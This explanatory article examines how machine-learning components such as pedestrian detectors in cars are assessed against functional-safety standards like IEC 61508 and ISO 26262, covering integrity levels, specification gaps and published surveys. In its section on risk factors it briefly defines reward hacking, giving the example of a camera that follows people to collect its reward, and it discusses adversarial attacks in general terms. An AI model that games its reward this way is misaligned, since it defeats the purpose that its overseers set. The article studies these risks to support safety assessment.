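# What safety engineering requires of machine learning, and how ML methods are assessed against safety standards

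## How safety engineers establish safety, and how machine learning differs

Safety engineering means designing machines, vehicles, aircraft and industrial plants so that they cause harm no more often than society accepts. Much of it now concerns electronics and software, because computers brake cars, control aircraft and shut down chemical reactors. Functional safety is the branch that deals with systems like these, which must act to prevent harm. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998. Committees for cars, railways and process plants have since adapted it to their fields.

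The standard was developed around parts that engineers design by writing down what a part must do, building it to that description and checking the result against it. In machine learning (ML), developers instead collect examples of correct answers and use an algorithm to find a program that reproduces them. The resulting component can perform very well and still lack most of the documents that a safety assessor expects.

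### Hazard, risk and safety function

IEC 61508 defines the basic terms of safety engineering precisely. Most of these definitions also appear in ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Harm is injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a spinning blade. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, which lets engineers compare a rare reactor meltdown with a frequent car crash. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, and engineers consider a system safe when its risk stays within that level, without promising zero risk.

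*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes the tolerable level of risk as the outcome of a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. No formula determines it. The level differs between an airliner and the same aircraft in military service, and it becomes stricter as a technology matures. The Wright brothers accepted risks that passengers today would not. In 2022, commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights, or one fatal accident in about 25,000 years of daily flying.

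Engineers reduce risk in a fixed order of preference. They first try to design the hazard away, then add guards and protective devices, and only then rely on warnings to the user. Functional safety is part of the second step. A safety function is meant to bring a system to a safe state, or keep it there, with respect to a particular hazard. IEC (2004), a basic guide to the standard, distinguishes functional safety from other protection using the example of an electric motor that may overheat. A sensor that cuts the current before the motor overheats is an example of functional safety, but better insulation is not, because it protects against the same hazard passively.

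The guide also works through the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts for cleaning. Hazard analysis identifies the safety function: when the cover rises by 5 mm or more, the motor loses power and a brake stops the blade within one second. Risk assessment then determines how dependable this function must be, based on the severity of the injury (a bruise or a lost hand) and how often someone lifts the cover.

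The same reasoning applies to a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera behind the windscreen takes, say, thirty images a second, and a neural network marks the pedestrians in each one. Ordinary software then estimates their distance and closing speed and applies the brakes when a collision is near. The safety function includes everything from the lens to the brake discs, and the network is one part of it. The network can cause an accident by missing a person in the car's path, or by reporting a person who is not there, so that the car brakes hard with a lorry close behind.

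Some invented but realistic figures show how a requirement on the network follows from the hazard. At 50 km/h, a car's speed *v* is 13.9 m/s. If it brakes with a deceleration *a* of 8 m/s², it stops in *v*²/2*a*, or about 12 metres. If half a second passes between the image and full braking, the car travels another 7 metres. The network must therefore report any pedestrian in the car's path from images taken at least 19 metres away.

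### The V-model

Safety standards arrange this work in a sequence. According to the National Academies, the usual steps are hazard analysis, risk assessment, mitigation of each risk, a written specification of safety requirements, design and development, verification and validation, maintenance and monitoring, and certification documents.

Engineers often draw the development part of the sequence as a V. The left branch runs down from requirements for the whole system to the detailed design of each part, and implementation is at the bottom. The right branch runs back up through tests of parts, assemblies and the finished product, and each test checks the work against the document at the same level on the left. This arrangement is meant to catch mistakes early, because a mistake in the requirements costs far more to fix once later work depends on it.

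Verification means checking that a part meets its specification, while validation means checking that the finished system is safe for its intended use. If the engineers who wrote a car's braking requirements forgot about people in wheelchairs, every part could pass verification and the car would still be unsafe. Only validation could reveal the omission, because it tests the finished car among the people it will meet.

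### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades the dependability of a safety function in four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. Each level has one numerical target for functions needed at most once a year and another for those needed more often or continuously.

| Level | Rare demands: dangerous failures per demand | Frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour | The hourly limit as an average interval |
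|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | below 0.1 | below 0.00001 | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | below 0.01 | below 0.000001 | 114 years |
| SIL 3 | below 0.001 | below 0.0000001 | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | below 0.0001 | below 0.00000001 | 11,400 years |

The target for a safety function depends on how often an accident can be tolerated. Suppose a vessel would burst once in ten years without protection, and its owner and the regulator tolerate one burst in 5,000 years. If *p* is the probability that the protection fails on demand, the vessel bursts 0.1 × *p* times per year on average. This must not exceed 0.0002, so *p* may be at most 0.002, and the function needs SIL 2. The general part of the current edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) sets the lowest target for a single system at 0.00001 failures per demand, or one failure in a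 billion hours. The committee believed complex electronics could not achieve lower failure rates.

ISO 26262 gives cars their own scale, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D. Engineers assign a level based on the severity of the possible injury, the driver's exposure to the situation and the driver's chance of controlling it. Aviation grades software from level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to level A, where a failure could be catastrophic.

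### Three sources of danger

Hardware fails at random. Nobody can predict when a particular solder joint will crack or an image sensor will stop working, but a manufacturer can measure the failure rate across thousands of copies. Duplicating a part reduces the risk. If one relay fails to cut the current on one demand in a thousand, two relays that fail independently will both fail on about one demand in a million.

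A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake, and only a change to the design, process or documentation can remove that cause. If a programmer confuses feet with metres in the distance software, every car of that model has the error and brakes too late in the same circumstances. A second copy of the program would make the same error at the same time. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, functional safety focused on random failures while systems relied on hardware, and shifted towards systematic failures as software took over.

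A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in performance or specification that can cause harm even though nothing has broken. For example, a network might fail to detect a pedestrian under a large umbrella at dusk, even though the camera works and the code has no bugs. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases in cars.

Most dangerous errors of an ML component are of this last sort, but they also fit the definition of a systematic failure. After training, a network is normally a fixed function, so the same image produces the same output in every car, and only a change to the design, usually retraining, corrects a missed detection. ISO/IEC TR 5469 therefore addresses ML by extending the list of measures against systematic failures.

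### Why the standard prescribes a process

Engineers can compare a random failure rate directly with a SIL target, but they have no comparable rate for systematic failures. Every copy of a product shares the same defect, so a thousand cars count as one sample. Whether the defect causes a failure depends on which situations arise. Once engineers find the defect, they remove it, so the earlier failure record no longer describes the current product. The IEC also acknowledges in its 2004 guide that complex electronics make it impossible in practice to test all possible behaviour.

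The 2010 IEC standard states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". It nevertheless lets a developer claim the target failure rate for a safety function after meeting all the standard's requirements. These requirements prescribe how people must specify, design, review, test and document the work, with more rigour at higher levels. A draft of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps this provision almost word for word. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

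The numbers in the table make this foundation look stronger than it is. A SIL 3 claim for software means that its developers took the precautions the industry associates with SIL 3, not that anyone has watched the software run for 1,140 years. According to the standard, the link between the precautions and the level is based on practical experience and judgement. This is respectable evidence for software that people write from a specification, because the industry has long experience with it. The industry has little experience with learned components, and the precautions often don't apply to them.

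### How developers make an ML component

Developers of the pedestrian network start by collecting perhaps a million images from test cars. Annotators then draw a box around each person and label it "pedestrian". They make mistakes, and the National Academies note that missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong labels can all harm the trained network.

The developers then choose a network, which is a formula with millions of adjustable numbers (its weights), and a loss function, which measures how wrong an output is. A common choice for the label is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigned to the right answer. With *p* at 0.9 the loss is 0.11, and with *p* at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes cost most. Training looks for weights *w* that make the average loss over all *N* examples small:

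*L*(*w*) = (1/*N*) × the sum of the losses on the *N* examples

The algorithm computes how a slight change in each weight would affect *L*, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers *L*, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Developers make some choices outside this loop, such as the size of the network, the length of the steps, when to stop, and the confidence at which a mark counts as a pedestrian. They tune these by training several versions, scoring each on data kept out of training, and picking the best. They then run the chosen version once on a held-out test set, which has played no part in training or tuning, and report the score. If they scored the network on its training examples instead, one that had only memorised them would look perfect. If developers repeatedly use the test set to choose between versions, it becomes tuning data and the score overstates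 the network's performance.

Because the formula averages errors over all cases, a low average can hide dangerous failures on uncommon ones. If one pedestrian in a hundred in the test images uses a wheelchair, a network that misses every wheelchair user and finds everyone else detects 99% of pedestrians. The National Academies identify this as a general tendency of statistical learning, which lowers the overall error rate by allowing more mistakes on uncommon cases.

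### The two processes side by side

On the left branch of the V, engineers start from the hazard and derive a written requirement for each part. ML developers usually start from whatever data they can get. No one can turn a requirement such as "Report every pedestrian from 19 metres" into a complete rule about pixels, so in practice the training examples replace the specification.

Further down the V-model, each piece of the design corresponds to a requirement, and a reviewer can ask a programmer which lines of code implement it. A trained network has no such lines, because its behaviour is spread over all its weights, none of which a person chose. The Bureau of Indian Standards text treats the C++ libraries that multiply the network's matrices as ordinary code that assessors can review under the existing software rules. The V-model therefore still fits the software that runs the network,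 but not the trained network that identifies pedestrians.

The closest thing to verification in ML is the test-set score, but it falls short in two ways. Developers compare the score with those of other networks or with a round number, whereas verification requires a target derived from the hazard. They also tend to draw the test images from the same collection as the training images, so the test set has the same gaps as the training set. In a conventional project, a separate team plans and carries out the checks. The National Academies want ML projects to do the same. The checking team would write its own data requirements, collect its own images and measure errors separately for each driving scenario, with lower permitted error rates where the harm is worse. This would bring ML much closer to the V-model, but it requires a second data collection and helps only with scenarios that someone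 has listed.

The word "validation" means different things to ML developers and safety engineers. ML developers validate a model by scoring it on a "validation set", the data they use to tune it and choose between versions. On the V-model, this happens at the bottom, during implementation and before verification begins. Safety engineers validate the complete car, at the top of the right branch. If a supplier reports a "validation accuracy of 97%", the figure is how one candidate network scored on images that helped to select it. An assessor could misread it as meaning that somebody has shown the braking function to be fit for the road, so "tuning data" would be a safer name for the validation set.

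Maintenance also differs between conventional software and machine learning. When a programmer corrects a confusion of feet and metres, a reviewer can trace which other functions use the changed lines and repeat their tests. When developers add umbrella pictures to the training data and retrain the network, every weight may change. The network may now detect the pedestrian under the umbrella but miss a cyclist it previously detected, and developers cannot tell from the old test results which answers have changed.

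## The properties asked of ML components, and how far practice supplies them

A retrained network may well be safer than the one it replaces, but nobody has grounds for saying so until it is retested. Safety engineers treat that loss of evidence as a problem in itself. A property of an ML component is therefore a safety requirement if its absence opens a path to harm or removes a way to show that no such path exists.

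A network that stops detecting people in fog can lead directly to harm. If nobody can inspect a network, it might still detect every pedestrian, but engineers lose one way to check whether it does so for good reasons. The National Academies give the example of a system that distinguished bears from dogs by the snow in the background. A pedestrian network could similarly rely on kerbs and crossing stripes, in which case it would score well on pictures of city streets but miss a person who has climbed out of a broken-down car on a motorway.

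Other properties fail this test. A company that can't reuse its pedestrian network in a warehouse robot has to pay for a second network, but nobody gets hurt. Whether a property passes also depends on the system. Response time is a requirement for emergency braking, where a half-second delay adds 7 metres to the stopping distance, but only a convenience for software that sorts photographs.

### Three published lists

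*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveys methods for producing evidence that an ML component is safe enough for its intended use. It groups the methods under 14 desirable properties ("desiderata") across four stages of development and use.

| Stage | Property | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Relevant | The data suit the intended place of use (German road signs do not suit a British car) |
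| Data management | Complete | The samples cover the range of inputs, in suitable combinations |
| Data management | Balanced | No class or feature has far too few samples compared with the others |
| Data management | Accurate | Sensors, annotators and software recorded the world correctly |
| Model learning | Performant | The model scores well on measures that matter to the system |
| Model learning | Robust | The model works well on inputs that differ from the training data |
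| Model learning | Reusable | Developers can use the model, or parts of it, in other systems |
| Model learning | Interpretable | The model supplies material that helps people analyse its outputs |
| Model verification | Comprehensive | The checks cover every requirement, every operating condition and the earlier properties |
| Model verification | Contextually relevant | The checks concern things that matter in use, such as weather rather than image contrast |
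| Model verification | Comprehensible | The people who rely on the results can understand them and their limits |
| Deployment | Fit for purpose | The model suits the particular system that contains it |
| Deployment | Tolerated | The rest of the system copes with an occasional wrong output |
| Deployment | Adaptable | Engineers can readily change the model after deployment |

Not all of these are properties of the network. The verification entries apply to the checks, and "tolerated" applies to the rest of the car. Ashmore and colleagues include "tolerated" because they consider it unreasonable to expect ML models to be as reliable as conventional components.

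Clause 8 of the Bureau of Indian Standards text, ISO/IEC TR 5469, reviews the literature on properties and risk factors. It mixes qualities that a component should have with circumstances that make it more dangerous. It starts with the level of automation, or how far a system works without human supervision. A person can supervise the system and override its decisions, but this can introduce new risks. In the clause's example, a driver who hasn't noticed black ice takes over from an automated car because its cautious driving makes no sense to them.

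The clause then distinguishes transparency from explainability. A system is transparent if the people concerned can get information about its internal processes, and explainable if it can express the main factors behind a result in a form that people understand. The clause's discussion of environment covers surroundings too complex to describe and the vague specifications that often accompany them. Vague specifications are a safety problem because the definition of the safety function depends on them.

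The clause also covers changes in the environment. In data drift, the inputs come to differ from the training data, for instance when a factory replaces a sensor with a new variant. In concept drift, the right answer changes although the input stays the same. For example, a distance of two metres between a worker and a machine may no longer be safe after someone speeds up the machine.

Two further entries apply to systems that learn by trial and error from a reward. Reward hacking means collecting the reward in a way that defeats its purpose, as when a camera rewarded for detecting people follows them and misses events elsewhere. Safe exploration means preventing harm during the trials. The remaining headings are hardware faults, the maturity of the technology and resilience to deliberate attack.

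The National Academies state their position in eight findings:

- 3-1: ML components have significant error rates, because sensors capture only part of a scene and because learning is statistical.
- 3-2: Decisions based on their outputs are uncertain, so the system must hedge against the uncertainty or reduce it.
- 3-3: Many systems will meet new kinds of object, so developers need a continuing process for detecting them, collecting data and retraining.
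- 3-4: Engineers need to specify an ML component by the amount of training data and the kinds of variation in it.
- 3-5: ML components need to provide calibrated statements of their uncertainty.
- 3-6: Engineers need to test whether a component has learned spurious correlations, such as the one between bears and snow.
- 3-7: The validity of a component rests on assumptions that nobody can check before deployment, above all about novel inputs and conditions outside the intended domain.
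- 3-8: Current ML components fall short of safety-critical standards, and developers must redesign them to maintain verified accuracy throughout their operating domain.

Findings 3-1 and 3-7 describe limits that designers must work within, while 3-8 is an overall judgement of the technology. The others are closer to requirements. Finding 3-2, for example, means that a car whose camera shows an unidentifiable object 100 metres ahead should slow down and approach until the network can recognise it.

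### Where the lists agree and what they omit

| Concern | Ashmore and colleagues | Clause 8 of ISO/IEC TR 5469 | National Academies findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in place of a specification | Relevant, complete, balanced | Vague specifications | 3-4 |
| Inputs unlike the training data | Robust, fit for purpose | Data drift | 3-3, 3-7 |
| Stated confidence | An open problem under "tolerated" | Uncertainty, with no mention of calibration | 3-2, 3-5 |
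| Explanation | Interpretable | Transparency and explainability | 3-6, as an aid to testing |
| Wrong labels | Accurate | No heading (Clause 9 covers them) | None |
| Deliberate attack | Part of "complete" and "robust" | Its own heading | None |
| Human supervision | No separate property | Level of automation | None |
| Faults in the computing hardware | No separate property | Its own heading | None |

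The three lists agree most on the need to handle inputs that differ from the training data and the need for some form of explanation. Their agreement is weaker support than it would be if the lists were independent, because all three draw on the same research literature and the National Academies chapter cites the technical report.

The omissions mostly follow from what each group set out to do. Ashmore and colleagues follow a model through its development and explicitly leave out the assurance of the complete system, so they hardly mention the driver. Clause 8 has no heading for the error rate itself, so a reader who worked only from its headings could examine drift, attacks and hardware without checking how many pedestrians the network misses. The eight findings don't mention attacks, although the accompanying chapter requires tests for them and reports that the best networks reach only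 about 70% accuracy under attack on a well-known benchmark.

None of the lists sets a threshold for any property, so an assessor can use them to check whether a developer has considered every property on them, but not to pass or fail a component. Somebody still has to derive the thresholds from the hazard, as with the 19 metres for the pedestrian network.

### Which properties engineers can measure

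Developers can measure some of these properties directly. They can count the images in each class, record the error rate in each driving scenario and time the network, which does about the same amount of arithmetic on every image. Working out what these measurements imply is harder. Ashmore and colleagues describe a data set in which almost everyone is aged between 20 and 40. This imbalance is easy to detect, but they list its effect on the model's behaviour as an open problem.

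Other measurements apply to the road only if the test data resemble what the car will encounter. Engineers can measure calibration on test images, and they can test a novelty detector, which should recognise unfamiliar inputs, on objects kept out of training. According to the National Academies, nobody can check before deployment whether those objects are typical of the unfamiliar ones the car will meet.

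Completeness is even harder to achieve. A small grey image of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256^65,536 forms, a number with almost 158,000 digits. Nearly all of these images are noise. A road camera could produce only a tiny fraction of them, and nobody can specify exactly which ones. Ashmore and colleagues include views through a lens with a fly on it in that fraction, because a fly is part of the environment. They treat a cracked lens separately, as a failure elsewhere in the system. The data should cover both cases.

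Whether an explanation is comprehensible depends on its readers, so the most direct test is to give it to the people who will use it. The 2019 survey lists 35 open problems: 11 in data management, 10 in learning, 8 in verification and 6 in deployment. Some were still open six years later, when Finding 3-6 included a call for better explanation methods and better test data.

### Conflicts between properties

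Even where engineers can measure two properties, improving one may worsen the other. The most familiar conflict is between missed pedestrians and false alarms. Developers can reduce misses by lowering the confidence threshold for detecting a pedestrian, but this also increases false alarms. At thirty images a second, the network processes 108,000 images an hour. If one image in a million produced a false alarm, and the car braked each time, it would make an unnecessary emergency stop about every nine hours of driving.

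The software could wait for five more images to confirm the first. This takes a sixth of a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.3 metres, so the required detection distance grows from 19 metres to more than 21. The extra images may also help less than they seem to, because a shadow that causes an error in one image will probably cause the same error in the next five.

For *Safety through Machine Learning Applications*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Jacobs (2018) interviewed a chemical-industry safety specialist who had seen this conflict with ordinary alarms. The specialist said that extra sensors usually produce extra false alarms, and that operators who hear too many get used to them. In a simulation based on a railway case, Jacobs found that algorithms with equal overall performance could produce different proportions of misses and false alarms. A single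 score doesn't show that balance, which should be chosen as part of the risk assessment.

Developers can make a model more explainable by restricting its complexity, but both Ashmore and colleagues and the Bureau of Indian Standards text warn that this may lower its performance. Even a simpler model, such as a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions), can grow too large for anyone to understand in a real application. An explanation can also be clear but wrong, and an assessor who trusts a wrong explanation of why the network detected a pedestrian may be worse off than one who has no explanation.

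Balancing the training data can spoil a network's calibration. Suppose wheelchair users produce a certain blurred shape three times as often as other pedestrians do. If half the pedestrians in the training images use wheelchairs, a network that has learned the frequencies correctly will give the shape a 75% probability of being a wheelchair user. On a road where one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair, the correct figure is 3/(3 + 99), or about 3%. The National Academies still want developers to increase the share of rare and dangerous cases in training, because otherwise training gives them too little weight. They propose calibrating the network on a separate data set that matches real conditions as closely as possible, and note that this set can be comparatively small.

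Adaptability conflicts with verification because a system that keeps learning in service moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. The Bureau of Indian Standards text therefore recommends great care before using such systems in the more critical roles.

According to two notes in Clause 8 of the same text, the properties that protect against malicious inputs and adversarial attacks "are contradictory to" those that ensure functional safety. An adversarial attack changes an input slightly, often in a way that people can't see, so that a network gives the wrong answer. The notes give no reason for the contradiction, but the defences listed in the clause suggest a possible one. Some of them compress each image or reduce its range of shades to remove the attacker's changes, which could also remove the faint contrast between a dark coat and a dark road. A filter that rejects suspicious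 images would leave the braking function without a picture for as long as the rejections last.

The notes overgeneralise the conflict between safety and security, which arises between particular defences and particular safety requirements. Ashmore and colleagues describe how adding correctly labelled adversarial images to the training data can reduce misclassification. A network that no longer misreads a sign with stickers on it is both safer and more secure. Engineers can look for a conflict by running the same braking tests with the defence on and off. Clause 8 also includes a sensible preliminary step of working out who could attack the system and whom the attack would hurt.

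### Studies of the gap between research and safety needs

Several groups have tried to measure how much attention researchers and developers give these properties. Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, suspected that researchers were putting ML into safety-critical systems faster than they examined the dangers. They searched 16 journals and conferences from 2015 to 2020 and found 140 relevant papers. Of these, 38 used ML in the design of safety-critical systems, 36 examined the safety of systems with ML components, and 74 used ML as a tool for safety analysis. Some papers fell into more than one category.

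The counts of 38 and 36 were nearly equal, contrary to the researchers' suspicion, so they also searched two transport conferences. One had published no papers on the safety of ML components in six years, and the other only a couple, compared with many that applied ML. But the researchers changed their method for this search, using only ML terms and assuming that the systems were safety-critical, which raises the count of applications. Work on the safety of ML in cars may also appear at safety conferences.

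The main count is also unreliable. The figures for the research communities add up to 41, 41 and 76, not 38, 36 and 74. The survey also counts eight papers from one ML conference as designs for safety-critical systems, but two of them concern "safe screening rules", a technique for discarding unneeded variables in statistical calculations. Askarpour and colleagues show that research on ML safety existed by 2020 and was scarce at two vehicle conferences, but their numbers can't support a precise ratio.

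Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, used a stricter procedure. Focusing mainly on transport, they searched seven databases for work published between January 2015 and September 2020 and got 13,464 results. They removed duplicates and irrelevant papers, and two reviewers scored each remaining paper for quality. Of the 217 papers in the final set, only 14 proposed a direct way to certify an ML system. The rest each addressed a single problem, such as robustness, uncertainty, explainability or verification, usually without referring to a standard's requirements.

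The figure of 14 probably understates the interest in certification, because the reviewers excluded workshop papers, position papers and research proposals, where early ideas about certification often appear. The search also ended more than three years before ISO/IEC TR 5469 came out. A more lasting concern is that small standard image collections were among the most common test data, including one of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels. Success on such images is poor evidence that a method will reliably detect pedestrians at dusk. A lack of industrial involvement doesn't explain the gap between these tests and real use, since 40% of the papers came from companies or from collaborations between companies and universities.

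Jacobs compared IEC 61508 and ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, with the known weaknesses of ML, and concluded that neither standard deals with a component's ability to make wrong predictions. He also interviewed the chemical-industry specialist and a researcher on automated driving. Both confirmed concerns he had found in the literature, but he acknowledges that two interviews are not a full validation. Part of his argument assumes that ML software changes its behaviour as it acquires new data. This is true of systems that learn in service, but not of a pedestrian-detection network whose weights stay fixed after training. His observation about wrong predictions applies to both.

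Surveys of practitioners are more recent. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) includes a 44-question survey of people with experience in areas such as model evaluation, AI auditing and assurance. Of the 1,720 candidates found through GitHub and LinkedIn, 143 responded (about 8%). The sample is large enough to show broad patterns of opinion among respondents, but people interested in auditing were probably more likely to reply. It also covers AI practitioners in general, so it doesn't represent the assessors who apply IEC 61508.

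*Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) reports a smaller survey, from August and September 2025, about quality attributes, the software engineer's term for properties such as robustness or explainability. It received 22 complete responses from a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial organisation. About 12 respondents (54.4%) either did not know the concept or had only read about it. Even if the 22 had been a random sample of ML developers, the true share could be anywhere from roughly 35% to 73%.

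## Specification: saying what the component must do

Engineers can only judge a property such as robustness or completeness once someone has decided what the component must do. Nobody can write a complete rule for recognising pedestrians in pixels, so developers have to combine incomplete rules with requirements on the data.

### Three ways to specify a pedestrian

A component can be treated as a function from inputs to outputs, and a specification limits which outputs are acceptable. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, express this with a precondition and a postcondition. Whenever an input meets the precondition, the input and its output together must meet the postcondition. A complete specification allows exactly one output for every legal input, while a partial specification allows at least one and sometimes more. "Return the same numbers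 in ascending order" is complete, because any list of numbers has only one sorted version.

A complete specification of "pedestrian" would settle how to classify every possible image, but partial specifications are easier to write. Salay and Czarnecki give the sufficient condition that anything with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is a pedestrian. They also give the necessary condition that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. A network satisfies both if it classifies every complete upright figure as a pedestrian and nothing of 8 feet or taller as one. A wheelchair user meets the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, so the specification allows the network to classify them either way.

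Each condition is weak on its own. A network can satisfy the height rule by always answering no, or the limb rule by always answering yes. Both conditions also have exceptions, since a shop-window mannequin has all the required limbs and a street performer on stilts may be too tall. Salay and Czarnecki claim only that the conditions hold with high likelihood. The height limit is also a judgement, which *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) had set at 9 feet.

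Another kind of partial specification is an invariant, which requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a given way. For example, if *g* shifts an image one pixel to the right, the network *F* should satisfy *F*(*g*(*x*)) = *F*(*x*) for every image *x*. Engineers can test this on unlabelled images because the test only compares the network's outputs with each other. It doesn't check whether those outputs are correct, so a network that consistently misses people in dark coats can pass.

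Rules about limbs also raise what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. A computer can't apply such a rule to pixels without a definition of a leg, and "leg" is as hard to define as "pedestrian". They suggest a description closer to the image, such as a jointed stick figure that software fits to the picture. Developers still have to train part of such a model from examples.

A data-set specification describes examples instead of the component's behaviour. It might require 5,000 images of wheelchair users, spread over given distances and lighting conditions, with a box of a given accuracy around each person. It doesn't directly define the correct output for any new image. According to the National Academies, safety then depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between several training examples should produce a response between their labels. They add that this is inherently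 difficult for some ML algorithms.

### The argument from missing specification

The lack of a complete specification has led some researchers to argue that learned perception cannot satisfy existing standards. For ISO 26262, the reasoning that Salay and colleagues examine comes down to three steps:

1. The standard requires a complete specification of each component.
2. A learned perception function has no complete specification.
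3. Nobody can therefore verify the function in the way the standard requires.

The demand for completeness comes from the V-model, where engineers check each stage of the design against the one above it. The standard's actual wording, as Salay and Czarnecki quote it, is looser and requires software units to be described in the detail "necessary for their implementation". The demand also covers only behaviour that affects safety. If the braking software uses the box around an object and ignores the label, the label's correctness needs no safety requirement.

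Ordinary software is often incompletely specified too, but that is a poor reason to accept more gaps in ML specifications. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites research on safety-critical systems that failed because of missing or misunderstood requirements, sometimes with loss of life. Gaps in ordinary software specifications are also easier to repair. If a specification for braking software omits what to do when a sensor fails, an engineer can add a sentence and a programmer can implement it, whereas adding sentences to a definition of a pedestrian will not make it complete.

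The second step is well supported for perception. Salay and colleagues cite evidence that rules alone can't capture everyday human categories, which also need examples. The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists the lack of a prior specification first among the problems with verifying AI. But the step doesn't apply to all ML. If a network is trained to imitate a slow, exact calculation, that calculation is a complete specification.

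Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing a stricter requirement. Salay and Czarnecki argue that "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" can't be fully specified, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can, and that programmers can meet it with radar or lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and conventional signal processing. A car that avoids all obstacles also avoids all pedestrians. The stricter requirement works less well for the car with the camera, which would need another sensor and would have to brake for drifting plastic bags, so the false alarms would return. And if the car can't avoid hitting one of two obstacles, it has to detect which one is a person.

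Even if the first two steps are correct, the third is too strong. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that about half of the verification and testing methods in ISO 26262 still work without a specification, provided that people can understand the implementation. With a specification but a network that nobody can interpret, they estimate that 97% of the testing methods remain usable but only 26% of the verification methods, so a specification alone would leave most verification methods unusable. They count reviews and analyses of the design as verification, and weight each method by how strongly the standard recommends it.

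Salay and colleagues propose relaxing the requirement for a complete specification. They would insist on conventional programming wherever such a specification is possible, and accept partial specifications for functions such as perception. Their argument therefore shows only that learned perception doesn't fit the standard as written, and a different standard might still cover it. But a complete specification lets an assessor trace each behaviour of a component back to the hazard it controls, so relaxing the requirement means finding something else to provide that link.

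### The strongest partial specification

In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki proposed a two-part replacement. For each safety requirement, developers would write the strongest partial behavioural specification they can, the one that leaves the least for ML to define. They would then write requirements for the data used in training, tuning and testing. An assessor would check that the two parts together adequately cover the inputs the component can receive. Developers would have to show that they need ML before doing any of this.

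The partial specification is useful at several stages. If snow on the ground shouldn't affect detection, developers can add artificial snow to existing images and keep the same labels. They can also choose a type of network that handles shifted images well, or add a penalty to the loss function for outputs that break a rule. After training, engineers can test the network against the rules, and software in the car can check the network's outputs while the car is driving.

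The last use needs its own hazard analysis. Suppose the software discards any "pedestrian" taller than 8 feet (2.4 metres) as a false alarm. A camera measures how large an object looks, so the software's estimate of height depends on its estimate of distance. If a person 1.8 metres tall stands 20 metres away and the software places them at 30 metres, it will calculate their height as 2.7 metres and discard a real pedestrian.

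The data requirements must achieve coverage in proportion to risk, with more examples of the situations where an error would do most harm. Salay and Czarnecki don't say how an assessor would tell whether a partial specification is the strongest possible, or strong enough. Seven years later, Shahbeigi and Hawkins still describe defining a sufficient partial specification as a challenge.

### From a stopping car to a labelled image

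The most detailed published example of this approach comes from researchers at the University of York and the car supplier Bosch. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, start with a requirement on the whole car, which they call Ego: "Ego shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing." The car drives itself on British roads in daylight and variable weather, using a stereo camera that takes 30 images a second. From this they derive requirements on the detector:

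- At 50 metres from the crossing, it must identify pedestrians on the crossing or close to it, which they take to mean within one metre.
- It must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame in five.
- It must place each pedestrian within 50 cm of their true position.
- It must perform as required in every situation within the stated operating conditions, and despite defined faults such as a scratched lens.

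The distance is longer than the 19 metres in the emergency-braking example because the car is meant to stop comfortably. Gauerhof and colleagues assume a speed of 60 km/h and braking that removes about 20 km/h each second, and conclude that the car needs around 50 metres to stop. Their arithmetic appears to be wrong. The car would stop in three seconds at an average speed of 30 km/h, so it would travel 25 metres. Fifty metres is how far it would travel in three seconds without slowing down. The error is on the safe side, since the extra 25 metres gives the car another 1.5 seconds to detect the person and decide. But it changes the data developers need, because they must have images of people at twice the distance.

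The limit of one missed frame in five is easy to misread as an average. The software after the detector ignores changes that last for a single frame, so isolated misses do little harm. But if an assessor averaged the misses over a second, the detector could miss six frames in a row and still pass. At 60 km/h the car would travel 3.3 metres in that time. The requirement should therefore limit misses to one in any five consecutive frames.

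Fourteen further requirements concern the data. The images must show roads from a driver's viewpoint, British types of crossing and pedestrians who might use them. They must cover a sufficient range of weather, people, distances, partly hidden pedestrians and sensor faults. Every pedestrian needs a correct label, and the box around each one must contain the whole body and be no more than 10% too large in any dimension. The detector's error is measured against these labels, so if a box leaves out an arm, a detector could appear to meet the 50 cm limit while exceeding it.

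Gauerhof and colleagues then compared these requirements with JAAD, a public collection of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe. The cameras and their positions were acceptable, but the collection had no pelican crossings (a British type with traffic lights), no people with disabilities, no umbrellas and no fog. Most pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. The documentation also did not describe how the bounding boxes were checked.

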